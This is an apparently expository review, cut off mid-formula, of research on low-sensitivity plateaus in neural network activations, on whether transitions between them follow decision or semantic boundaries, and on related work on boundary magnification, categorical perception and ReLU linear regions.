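# Low-sensitivity plateaus in neural network representations and whether they match semantic boundaries

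## Plateaus, transitions and two kinds of boundary

Activation plateaus are regions of a neural network's internal space in which moving a point barely changes the network's output. Each point represents an activation, the fixed-length list of numbers that one stage of the network computes, and the space has one dimension for each number in the list. Researchers test how sensitive the output is by moving an activation and running the rest of the network from the new position. In many trained networks, they find wide plateaus separated by narrow zones, called transitions, where a move of the same size changes the output a great deal. Some authors call plateaus stable regions or basins.

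It is much less clear what the plateaus correspond to. A transition might lie where the network's answer changes, or where a person would say the input's meaning changes. These two places differ whenever the network makes a mistake or gives the same answer to inputs with different meanings.

Whether plateaus match semantic boundaries matters for steering, robustness and finding features. Steering means adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) that it may work by moving the activation from one plateau to another. If so, the layout of the plateaus determines how large the vector should be. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) that resistance to deliberately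 misleading inputs is associated with activations that lie far from the places where the network's response bends. But a plateau that extends past a real change of meaning is a defect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) looking for a network's features, the directions that represent concepts, by measuring which directions disturb the output most. This method needs no labelled examples of the concept.

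### From an input to a prediction

An image classifier takes pixel values as input. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs, using learned weights, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

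A transformer language model does something similar with text. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In each layer, the attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns those logits into probabilities for the next token. The prediction comes from the last position, which, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, is the only one with access to the entire input.

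Of the models studied in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), OLMo-7B has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The much smaller Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers, 896 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Even 896 dimensions are too many to survey exhaustively, so experimenters sample the space along lines, circles and occasionally flat slices.

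### The interpolation test

The standard experiment is an interpolation test based on activation patching. Activation patching overwrites some activations during one run of a model with values saved from another run (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the interpolation test, the new values are a blend of two saved activations.

1. Choose two prompts. One pair that Janiak and colleagues used is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The model's top predictions for the next token are "quiet" and "a".
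2. Run the model on both and record the activation at the last token, at some early point such as the output of the first layer. Call the two activations A and B.
3. Pick a number α between 0 and 1 and compute A + α(B − A). At α = 0 this is A, at α = 1 it is B, and in between it is a point on the straight line that joins them.
4. Run the model on the first prompt again, put the blended activation in the place of A, and let the remaining layers finish.
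5. Measure how far the new output lies from the output for A. Call this distance d(α).
6. Repeat for many values of α (Janiak and colleagues used 50) and plot the distances.

A straight rising line means that the output changes at a steady rate from A to B. A curve that stays flat, jumps and goes flat again means that A and B sit on two plateaus with a transition between them. Because the test only covers the line between A and B, a smooth curve does not rule out transitions elsewhere around either point.

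The choice of prompts also affects what the output at α = 1 represents. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, this output is the model's ordinary output for the second prompt. If the prompts are unrelated, it is not, because the later attention blocks still draw on the earlier tokens of the first prompt and so combine B with a context it didn't come from.

Raw distances differ from pair to pair, and experimenters therefore rescale them. Two versions are in use. Janiak and colleagues plot d(α)/d(1), the distance from the starting output as a fraction of the distance reached at the end. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, plot

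||x − A|| / (||x − A|| + ||x − B||),

where x is the output for the blended activation and A and B now stand for the outputs at the two ends, with the double bars denoting the length of a vector. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and if the output travels in a straight line from one end to the other they agree exactly. They part company when the output wanders off. Suppose that halfway along the path the output is equally far from both ends, at ten times the distance between them. The first measure gives 10, which nobody would overlook. The second gives 0.5, the same value as an output sitting quietly at the midpoint.

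Interpolating in a straight line has its own drawback, because the blended vector changes length and turns at an uneven rate. If two activations have equal length and are at right angles, the point halfway between them has only 71% of their length, and the blended vector's direction changes twice as fast there as at the ends of the path. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before processing it, so they respond mostly to its direction. Part of the steepness in the middle of a curve may therefore come from this geometry alone. Janiak and colleagues accept straight lines because, they argue, in so many dimensions most of them stay close to the sphere on which activations lie. That is true only if the two activations already point in fairly similar directions.

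Rotation avoids the problem. The experimenter picks a unit vector u at right angles to the activation a and moves along

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ||a|| · u,

which changes the direction by the angle θ and leaves the length as it was. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, the first plateau experiments on a language model, ran both straight and rotated versions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate too, and summarise each curve by its plateau-breaking angle, the smallest θ at which the output has moved further than a set threshold. Finlayson and colleagues follow the full circle. They tried straight lines first and ran into trouble at the far ends, where the activation had become so long that the layers merely added a near-constant vector to it.

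### How large, how flat and where

The term "plateau", suggested by flat stretches in plots, had no fixed meaning until the thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defined it. Let f be the network, or the part of it after the chosen layer, and let a be an activation. The activations whose outputs fall within a ball of radius r around f(a) form a set that may have several disconnected pieces. The plateau of a is the piece that contains a.

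A larger r gives a plateau that contains the smaller one, so plateaus are nested and have no single correct size until someone chooses r. If the balls around two outputs do not overlap, neither do their plateaus.

Under this definition, every activation in every continuous network has a plateau. Continuity means that small enough moves of the input keep the output within any given distance of its original value, so some ball of activations around a always qualifies. Nonaka notes that the argument also covers a randomly initialised network. It even covers the function f(x) = 2x, which is not flat anywhere, but where the plateau of any point is the ball of radius r/2 around it.

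So the existence of plateaus in this sense is not a discovery, but experiments can discover how big they are compared with the distances between natural activations (those produced by real inputs rather than constructed by an experimenter), how flat they are compared with the transitions around them, and where they lie. Training affects all this, since the interpolation curves that Janiak and colleagues obtained from randomly initialised models were close to straight lines.

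Researchers usually measure flatness by sensitivity, the amount a later quantity changes per unit of movement in the activation. For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian J, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) reduce this matrix to one number, ||J||, by squaring all its entries, adding them and taking the square root. Adding random noise of small variance ε to every input coordinate produces an expected squared change in the output of approximately ε||J||². Novak and colleagues applied this to the inputs of image classifiers, but the same calculation works at any layer.

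This is an average over all directions, so a network can have low average sensitivity and still respond strongly to changes in a few directions. Finlayson and colleagues instead measure sensitivity along a single path, using what they call speed, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves around the circle.

Sensitivity and Nonaka's definition do not always give the same boundaries. A long gentle slope has low sensitivity at every point, but the output leaves the ball if the slope is long enough. A sharp but tiny step shows clearly in the Jacobian, but the definition does not detect it because the output stays inside the ball.

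### Where the answer changes and where the meaning changes

A decision boundary is the set of points where the network's top answer changes, whether or not that answer is correct. In a classifier, these are the points where two categories tie for the highest logit. The same definition applies to language models if one treats a single step of text generation as a choice among all tokens in the vocabulary, as *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) does. Finding the boundary for whole generated passages takes too much computation, and plateau experiments mostly consider only the next token.

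A semantic boundary is the set of points at which the correct category, or the meaning, changes, and its location does not depend on the network. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this separation precise for images. It assumes an oracle O, in practice a group of people, that gives every image its true label or declares it unlabelable. A classifier f can then fail in two ways near an image x that it labels correctly. A small alteration may produce an image x* for which f(x*) differs from f(x) although O(x*) = O(x). Or the alteration may change the true label to a different one while f(x*) still equals f(x). In the paper's example of the second failure, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly insensitive classifiers still label it a 3.

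Writers on language models often conflate the two kinds of boundary. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "concept region" for each token as the set of points where that token has the highest logit, and describes the edges of these regions as "maximally ambiguous semantic states". But an activation where "big" and "large" tie for the top logit lies on such an edge, and its meaning is hardly ambiguous. Activations in the same region can also have opposite meanings. For example, a favourable and a hostile film review can both reach a point where a full stop has the highest logit.

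With the boundaries kept apart, an experiment on transitions can come out in several ways:

- Transitions lie where both the answer and the meaning change. A mostly accurate classifier will produce this result often, and it cannot tell anyone which of the two the transition follows, because the boundaries coincide.
- Transitions lie at decision boundaries only. The output jumps where the network's answer flips, including places where the flip is a mistake.
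- Transitions lie at semantic boundaries only. The two film reviews would have a transition between them in some hidden layer even though the predicted token is the same for both.
- Transitions lie at neither, and follow something else, such as the part of speech of the last word or an accident of how long the activations are.
- A semantic boundary has no transition at all. The 3 that became a 5 is a case where the answer stays put across a change of meaning, and it would belong here if the output also changed only gradually along the way.

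More than one of these can be true of the same network, in different places or at different layers. Errors, paraphrases, and inputs with the same continuation but different meanings are the informative cases, because the boundaries do not coincide there.

Hidden layers pose a further difficulty because people can't look at the midpoint between two activations and say what it shows, as they can with an altered image. In general, no input produces that midpoint. An experimenter can locate a decision boundary on the path from A to B by running the rest of the network and checking where the top answer changes. There is no equivalent way to locate the semantic boundary, because the experimenter knows only what the two ends mean. The experimenter therefore has to use a coarser test, which is whether pairs with different meanings show a transition more often, or a sharper one, than pairs with the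 same meaning.

### Flat probabilities from a function with no flat parts

Some plateaus come from the choice of measurement. Consider a network with one internal number x and two possible answers. Let the logit difference between the answers be 10x, so that the probability of the first answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)).

The slope of p is 10p(1 − p). It is 2.5 at x = 0, where p is one half, but only about 0.07 at x = −0.5, where p is about 0.007, which is smaller by a factor of nearly 40. If we run the interpolation test on the probabilities from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5, the curve looks like a typical pair of plateaus. A fifth of the way along the path, p has covered only 4% of its total change, while the logit difference has covered exactly 20% because its slope is 10 everywhere.

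Nonaka's definition gives the same contrast. With p as the output and r = 0.1, the plateau of x = 0 extends 0.04 to either side, while the plateau of x = −0.5 extends from −∞ to about x = −0.21. With the logit difference as the output, all plateaus have the same size.

The softmax produces these plateaus because a probability already close to 0 or 1 cannot move much further, an effect called saturation. Nothing inside this network separates one region from another. Saturation complicates the comparison with semantic boundaries because the sensitivity, 10p(1 − p), is largest where p is one half, which is the decision boundary. A plot of probabilities will therefore tend to show a transition there whatever the underlying layers have learned.

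Novak and colleagues derived an approximate bound in which the slope of the correct category's probability, p, scales with p(1 − p), and measurements on a trained image classifier agreed with it. The formula also gives small slopes for confident mistakes, since p is then close to 0, and they found misclassified images whose sensitivity was many orders of magnitude below that of correctly classified ones. Low sensitivity of this sort indicates confidence, which may be misplaced. For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a single logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and that plots of probabilities are "overly sharp". They prefer differences between logits, which are a mostly linear function of the residual stream.

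Another common measure, the KL divergence between the original and altered probabilities, starts out flat in any smooth network. It is zero when the two distributions match and can never be negative, so for small moves it grows with the square of the distance. A move ten times smaller gives a value about a hundred times smaller.

For these reasons, experiments are more informative when they measure the logits or, better, the activations of a later hidden layer, before the final softmax is applied. If the curve is still flat there, the flatness comes from the layers in between. Saturation can still contribute, because each attention block contains its own softmax.

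## Image classifiers that stretch space along their decision boundaries

In 1999 Shun-ichi Amari and Si Wu proposed a way to improve support vector machines, classifiers that compare each new input with stored training examples using a similarity function called a kernel. The training examples nearest the decision boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. Amari and Wu trained a classifier, changed its kernel to increase distances around the support vectors, and trained it again. This moved easily confused inputs farther apart and improved accuracy on some small tasks.

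Amari and Wu built this stretching in by hand. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues tested whether neural networks learn it through ordinary training, and found that image classifiers generally do, with a few exceptions. Their 2023 paper, *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, appeared in 2026 as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*

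### How much a layer magnifies

Let Φ(x) be the activation of some hidden layer for the input x, and let J be the Jacobian of Φ. A small step δ in the input moves the activation by about Jδ, and the squared length of that movement is δᵀJᵀJδ. The matrix

g = JᵀJ

therefore gives the length of every small step as measured in the hidden layer. Its name is the metric, or pullback metric, because it carries the hidden layer's distances back to the input. The quantity √det g, the volume element, is the factor by which the layer multiplies the volume of a small region. If a layer stretches a tiny square by 3 in one direction and by 2 in the other, the volume element is 6.

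The volume element is the product of the stretch factors, so it doesn't always rise and fall with the sensitivity ||J||. If a layer stretches one direction by 10 and shrinks the other to a hundredth, the volume element is 0.1, but ||J|| is about 10. A low volume element therefore doesn't guarantee a plateau. The volume element also describes the map from the image to a hidden layer, while the interpolation tests on language models start at a hidden layer and measure effects later in the network.

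The simplest case has one input x and one hidden unit with weight 1 that computes tanh(x), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The unit's threshold, where its weighted input is zero, is at x = 0. The slope is 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at the threshold and 0.07 at x = 2. In one dimension the volume element is the size of the slope, so this unit magnifies lengths about 14 times more at its threshold than at x = 2.

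The threshold need not be the decision boundary, though. Suppose the output layer gives one answer when tanh(x) is above 0.9 and the other when it is below. The decision boundary is then at x = 1.47, where the slope is 0.19, less than a fifth of its peak. This network could classify every input correctly even though it stretches space most at x = 0 instead of at the decision boundary.

### Random networks have no preferred boundary

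In a layer with n units, the metric is an average over the units:

g = (1/n) Σ φ′(zⱼ)² wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ holds the weights of unit j, zⱼ is its weighted input and φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function. With an S-shaped function, every unit contributes a band of high sensitivity along its own threshold. If the weights are random, the bands run in all directions, and in a very wide layer they even out. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved that for infinitely many units with Gaussian random weights, the magnification depends only on the distance of x from the origin. For one S-shaped function it falls steadily with that distance, and for powers such as x² it rises. Either way, it has nothing to do with the categories, unless these happen to differ in distance from the origin.

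A very wide network can learn to classify while its weights change so little that the hidden layer keeps its original symmetric geometry. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues saw a similar trend in small experiments on the XOR problem, which has four training points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. They trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden units, and the wider ones learned the right answers sooner and had magnification closer to circular symmetry.

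### From a wavy line to photographs

A harder two-dimensional task produced the expected ridge. The training data were 400 random points in a square, labelled by whether they lay above or below the wave y = 0.6 sin(7x − 1). The networks had one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 units. Before training, the peaks of the volume element were not clearly related to the wave. After training, they lay near the boundary at all three widths, although five units were too few to trace the curve properly. The ridge was uneven, and highest near the crests of the wave. In a network with three hidden layers of eight units each, all three layers magnified the area around the boundary, and the contrast with the rest of the square grew from one layer to the next.

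Zavatone-Veth and colleagues first tested image classification on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network had a single hidden layer of 2,000 units and classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. They took two images, such as a 7 and a 6, mixed their pixels in varying proportions and computed the volume element for each mixture. At the start of training, the volume element varied between the two images without a clear pattern. By the end, it was large in the middle, roughly where the prediction changed, and low near the two real digits. They also mixed three images to form a triangle of mixtures, and the volume element was large near its centre, where several decision boundaries meet.

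The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, was a ResNet-34, a deep network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input much as transformer layers do. It classified about 92% of test images correctly. Between images of a horse and a frog, and in triangles between images from three categories, the volume element was again largest around the decision boundaries. This was also true at the output of each of the network's four blocks, with the contrast weakest at the first and strongest at the last. Most of these networks used a smooth nonlinear function because the theory requires derivatives everywhere, but a version with ordinary ReLU units gave similar results. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 pattern as consistent with the MNIST one but less clear.

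The size of the effect is hard to judge from these plots, which show the logarithm of the volume element. An image here has 3,072 numbers and the last hidden layer only 512, so most directions in the input have no effect on the layer and det g is zero. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues therefore multiplied only the 512 nonzero stretch factors. A hundredfold difference in this product could come from an average difference of 0.9% in each direction (1.009^512 ≈ 100) or from a hundredfold difference in a single direction. Only the second would produce a sharp transition in an interpolation test, but both change the volume element by the same amount.

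Another weakness of pixel mixtures is that they look like double exposures, which the network never saw in training. A small check used more natural images from Dirty-MNIST, which contains digits generated to be ambiguous. A network trained only on clean digits had a larger volume element on average for the ambiguous ones, and the difference was far beyond chance for the digits 0, 7 and 9. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

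### Whether it could have been otherwise

Nayebi and Ganguli had already reported in 2017 that classifiers magnify areas near decision boundaries, using a metric built on the output probabilities. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues remark that this is in a sense bound to happen when the classifier is right. If the network confidently classifies one image as a horse and another as a frog, the probability of "horse" has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 somewhere between them, passing one half on the way.

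The metric adds to this. It uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes. For two categories, the magnification along a line is

√(p(1 − p)) · |L′|,

where p is the probability of one category and L′ is the slope of the logit difference. The first factor is largest at the boundary, so saturation alone can produce a peak there, as in the earlier example with a logit difference of 10x.

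A hidden layer's activation could change at a steady rate all the way from horse to frog, with only the output layer separating the two categories, as in very wide networks that keep their random geometry. A peak in a hidden layer's rate of change is therefore evidence about what training did to that layer. A peak is more surprising in an early layer than in the last hidden layer, which is one linear step from the logits and where the training objective most directly favors separating the categories.

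Good accuracy doesn't require the peaks either. A 2022 method by Radhakrishnan and colleagues learns one fixed rescaling of the input, so its magnification is the same everywhere. On some datasets it generalised better than fully trained deep networks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether stretching the boundary helps a network on new data, and they point out that too much stretching could make the network oversensitive to small changes in an image.

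### A wrong answer and a network without labels

Between a horse and a frog, the decision boundary and the semantic boundary mostly coincide. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also report a more informative comparison, using triangles whose three corners all show the same class. With three frogs, the ResNet-34 predicted "frog" throughout and the volume element varied only slightly. With three aeroplanes, the network misclassified part of the triangle as a ship, which created a decision boundary where no real category ends, and the volume element rose near it.

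We would expect this result if the stretching follows the network's predictions rather than the correct labels. However, the evidence is a picture of one triangle, with no count of how often this happens. The Dirty-MNIST result can't distinguish between these two explanations, because the network is likely to be uncertain about digits that are ambiguous to people.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without labels, using a self-supervised method called Barlow Twins. The network receives two distorted copies of each image and learns to give them matching activations, while keeping its units from duplicating one another. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's 512 final activations, and it classified 70% of test images correctly. The volume element was largest near this classifier's decision boundaries, even though the classifier was added after the network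 had been trained.

Training on images can produce some of the category structure without category labels. But part of the match between stretched regions and decision boundaries has a less interesting explanation. Suppose the activation stays near its starting value, crosses a wide gap quickly, and then stays near its final value. Almost any linear classifier that separates the two ends will change its prediction inside the gap, because most of the distance is there. The boundary may then lie in the stretched region because the classifier was fitted to a space that was already stretched.

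With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, the volume element instead dipped at the decision boundaries. SimCLR places its final vectors on a sphere of radius one, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that straight-line distances are the wrong measure for such a space. They did not repeat the calculation with distances along the sphere.

### Categorical perception

People show a similar effect, called categorical perception, in which differences across a category boundary seem larger than equal differences within a category. In 1957 Liberman and colleagues found that speakers of American English could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than two versions of "ba", even when the physical difference between the sounds was equally large.

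In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) applied the design of such experiments to neural networks. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to make series of images that gradually turn a 4 into a 9. Mixing the compressed versions instead of the pixels gave plausible digits all along the way. They then measured how much the hidden activations differed between neighbouring images. In an untrained network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the difference was roughly constant along the series. After training, it peaked clearly at the decision boundary. Averages over many digit pairs in a three-layer network showed the same peak in every layer, and it was more pronounced in deeper layers.

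Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs with about 95% accuracy. They tested it on a loop of 28 images that led from a dog to a cat, on to a second cat, then to a second dog and back to the first. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images differed noticeably only where the loop crossed between cat and dog. Activations in the first convolutional layers changed most where the pixels changed most, for instance when a tongue appeared in the dog's open mouth, and did not peak at the crossings between cat and dog. A sensitive zone in an early layer may therefore reflect only a conspicuous change in the image.

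This result and the ResNet-34 result were measured at different depths, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The ResNet-34 magnified the boundary even in its first block, but that block already contains several convolutional layers. In VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal again found that the first convolutional layers were hardly more category-specific than those of an untrained network, and that category specificity rose strongly towards the output.

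Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) explain the peak in *Category learning in deep neural networks* as a defence against noise. If a layer's activations are noisy, later layers can recover the position x of an input only approximately. Inside a category a small error is harmless, but near the boundary it can change the answer. For a wide layer with weak noise, they calculate that the information about the category lost in this way is

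½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx.

Here P(x) is how common inputs at x are, F_code(x) measures how strongly the layer responds to a small change in x, and F_cat(x) measures how quickly the true category probabilities change there. Keeping the loss small requires the layer to be highly sensitive where F_cat is high. They confirmed the pattern on another series from 4 to 9, where the trained layer's Fisher information peaked between the digits. The simpler activation difference used in 2020 had almost exactly the same shape.

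The peak can lie to one side of the boundary. For two categories, F_cat is p(1 − p) times the square of the slope of the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, where p is one half, but the slope may keep growing beyond it. For example, if two equally common categories are normally distributed on a line, one with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the boundary between them is at x = 0.24 (a second one, at −3.6, lies where there is little data). F_cat is highest at x = 0.81, where the broader category already has a probability of 72%. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the peak lies on the boundary when the two categories have the same spread. Otherwise it moves towards the broader one, usually slightly but sometimes far if the spreads are very unequal.

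In this theory, F_cat depends on the true categories, not on the network's answers. The prediction still doesn't distinguish the semantic boundary from the decision boundary, because it assumes a network that has learned the probabilities perfectly, and in such a network the two boundaries coincide. For imperfect networks, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive an approximate lower limit on the total error that uses the network's own estimated probabilities. This version is consistent with the example of the aeroplane mistaken for a ship.

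Later work has applied the metric to other tasks. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), a network with three tanh units learns to label points on a circle by which half they lie on, and it stretches the circle around the two places where the halves meet. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) uses the same metric on inputs that vary in several ways at once. For these inputs, the metric also measures how a layer's responses to the different variables are correlated.

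Such stretching could also come from the form of the input. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) contrasts learned categories with this structural explanation, in which a jump in the input's form imposes the categories, and uses the point where numbers gain a digit as its test case. Going from 99 to 100 adds a written digit, but the quantity grows by only one, as it does from 98 to 99. A language model's activations could therefore shift abruptly there even if the model had learned no category that ends at 99.

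## The linear pieces that make up a network and where their edges lie

In a network built from ReLU units, sensitivity is constant within regions and changes only at their edges. Because a ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, each unit is linear on either side of its threshold. As long as no unit crosses its threshold, the whole network is linear apart from an added constant. A region where this holds is a linear piece, often called a polytope or a linear region.

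Three units with a single input x are enough to make two plateaus with a transition between them. Let the output be

f(x) = 4 ReLU(x − 1) − 4 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.1 ReLU(x − 4).

| Piece | Units switched on | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 < x < 2 | first | 4x − 4 | 4 |
| 2 < x < 4 | first and second | 4 | 0 |
| x > 4 | all three | 0.1x + 3.6 | 0.1 |

In this example, the linear pieces match units of meaning poorly, even though the network applies the same formula to every input within a piece. The edge at x = 4 changes the slope by only 0.1, so for most purposes the upper plateau continues past it. If the network answers "yes" whenever f(x) is above 2, the decision boundary is at x = 1.5, in the middle of a piece. The transition has only two edges, and its steepness comes from the weights.

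Edges limit how often the slope can change. According to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026), gentle changes to a ReLU network's function need only a sparse rearrangement of edges, while a slope that changes rapidly and repeatedly needs dense, sharply bent edges.

With two inputs, the edge of a first-layer unit is a line. With more inputs, it is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The edges of later units bend where they cross earlier ones. Units after a hidden layer divide that layer's activation space in the same way. Researchers label each piece with a string of ones and zeros, called its spline code, that shows which units are on. Crossing an edge normally flips one digit, so there are at least as many edges between two points as there are digits that differ between their codes.

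### Far more pieces than categories

A network can have anywhere from one linear piece to a number that grows exponentially with its depth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that with random weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their experiments indicated that the number stays far below the exponential maximum after training.

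Özkan and Hirsch (2026) derived a formula for this average in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* and checked it by simulation. In one of their settings, random networks with two hidden layers of 64 units had about 54 pieces between x = −1 and x = 1.

These numbers are small only along a line. Patel and Montúfar (2024) point out in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that, in a space with many dimensions, the known upper limit on the average number of linear pieces is the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, that limit is still enormous.

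Real inputs also fall in many different pieces. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted on-off patterns in the two MLP blocks of a small transformer, each with 256 active ReLU units. The 220,738 samples produced 67,313 different patterns in the first block and 145,834 in the second. If each piece were a category, the categories in the second block would average only 1.5 samples each.

### The polytope lens

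In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed assigning meanings to groups of neighbouring pieces instead of single units, because many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Neighbouring pieces differ in whether one unit is active, so unless that unit has unusually large weights, the network treats inputs on both sides of the edge in nearly the same way. These differences add up over many edges. They therefore predicted that a trained network would have more edges between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.

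They tested this on InceptionV1. For pairs of images, they took the activations at a hidden layer, counted the digits that differed between the two spline codes, and divided by the distance between the activations to get the density of edges. They divided by distance because images of different classes produce activations that are farther apart, which would have more edges between them even if the edges were evenly spread. In the trained network, the density was lower for pairs of the same class, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not have this pattern. The difference in the trained network was small but highly statistically significant.

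This test compares only the two ends of each path, so it can't locate the edges. Black and colleagues also moved step by step from one activation to another and estimated the density around each point. On a path from an early layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed several times, but they call the trend relatively weak. Averages over 200 paths give even less support for a link between density and class boundaries. In the later layers, where comparing the end points had given the clearest result, the density fell along the path and levelled off, with no peak between the classes.

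A further prediction, that lengthening or shortening an activation would change the predicted class where edges are dense, only partly held. Edges were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, but this was also true of activations made of random noise. When Black and colleagues lengthened the activations, the predicted class often changed in regions with few edges, possibly because an activation can move far within a single linear piece, where even a gentle slope can eventually change the predicted class.

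They also clustered spline codes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Inputs with similar codes can therefore have similar meanings. But clustering the ordinary activations also gave meaningful clusters, so this result doesn't show that the edges in particular are the source of the meaning.

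### Edges that move during training

*Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023) first reported that edges move towards the decision boundary late in training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk linked this movement to robustness. To estimate how many edges lie near an image, they surround it with a small frame of points, usually 50, in pairs along 25 perpendicular directions. They run these points through the network and count the units that are on for some of them and off for others.

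In a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, this count fell at first, then rose, and began to fall again after about 10,000 training steps. Around the same time, the network began to resist adversarial images, which are slightly altered to cause mistakes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also began to resist them late, at about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones.

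During the second fall, edges also became rarer around randomly chosen points. To locate the edges, Humayun and colleagues computed all of them on a flat slice through three training images. Large pieces now surrounded the images, and the edges were concentrated along the decision boundary, where the slopes were also steepest. The researchers measured the fall by counting edges over about a thousand images or more, but their evidence for the concentration is pictures of a few slices.

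Patel and Montúfar ran similar experiments and supplied part of the theory. They averaged the density of edges over small random shifts in the units' thresholds, and proved that averaging this density over the data gives an upper limit on how much the output varies there. A function with few edges near the data is therefore fairly flat there, but one with many edges may or may not vary much.

Humayun and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits with random labels, so that the categories had nothing to do with the digits' shapes. This helps to separate the decision boundary from the semantic one. The number of edges near the training images still rose and then fell, although the fall came later when there were more images to memorise. Edges can therefore move away from the data late in training even when the categories are meaningless. Humayun and colleagues did not report whether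 the edges also gathered along the decision boundary in this case.

The migration also depends on the network's design. Batch normalization, a common method that rescales each unit's input using averages over a batch of training examples, keeps edges close to the data. The second fall was much weaker with batch normalization, and in a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset the count kept rising. The version of InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used has batch normalization, which may be one reason they found such a small difference between classes.

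Özkan and Hirsch measured the change directly, keeping the classes separate. They used 569 breast tumour samples, each with 30 measurements and a label of malignant or benign. They drew lines between pairs of samples held out from training and found the exact position of every edge on these lines, before and after training. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and reached 97% accuracy on the test samples. The table shows averages over 50 combinations of data split and starting weights.

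| Line between | Change in number of edges |
|---|---|
| Two malignant samples | −24.1% |
| Two benign samples | −22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign sample | +18.6% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% |

For each of the three kinds of line between samples, the number of edges changed in the same direction in all 50 combinations. In a network with three hidden layers, the changes were larger in deeper layers. Between two malignant samples, the number of edges fell by 8% in the first layer and 49% in the third. Between samples of different classes, it rose by 8% in the first layer and 31% in the third.

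This difference is much larger than in InceptionV1, but it comes from one dataset and small networks. The totals cover whole lines, so they don't show whether the added edges lie near the point where the prediction flips. At 97% accuracy, the true and predicted classes nearly always match, so the result can't show which of the two the difference depends on.

Edges can also move away from data for a reason that has little to do with categories. Many networks develop massive activations, a handful of numbers that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that these push the data away from the edges. If a unit has weights w and constant b, the distance from an activation x to its edge is

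|w·x + b| / ||w||.

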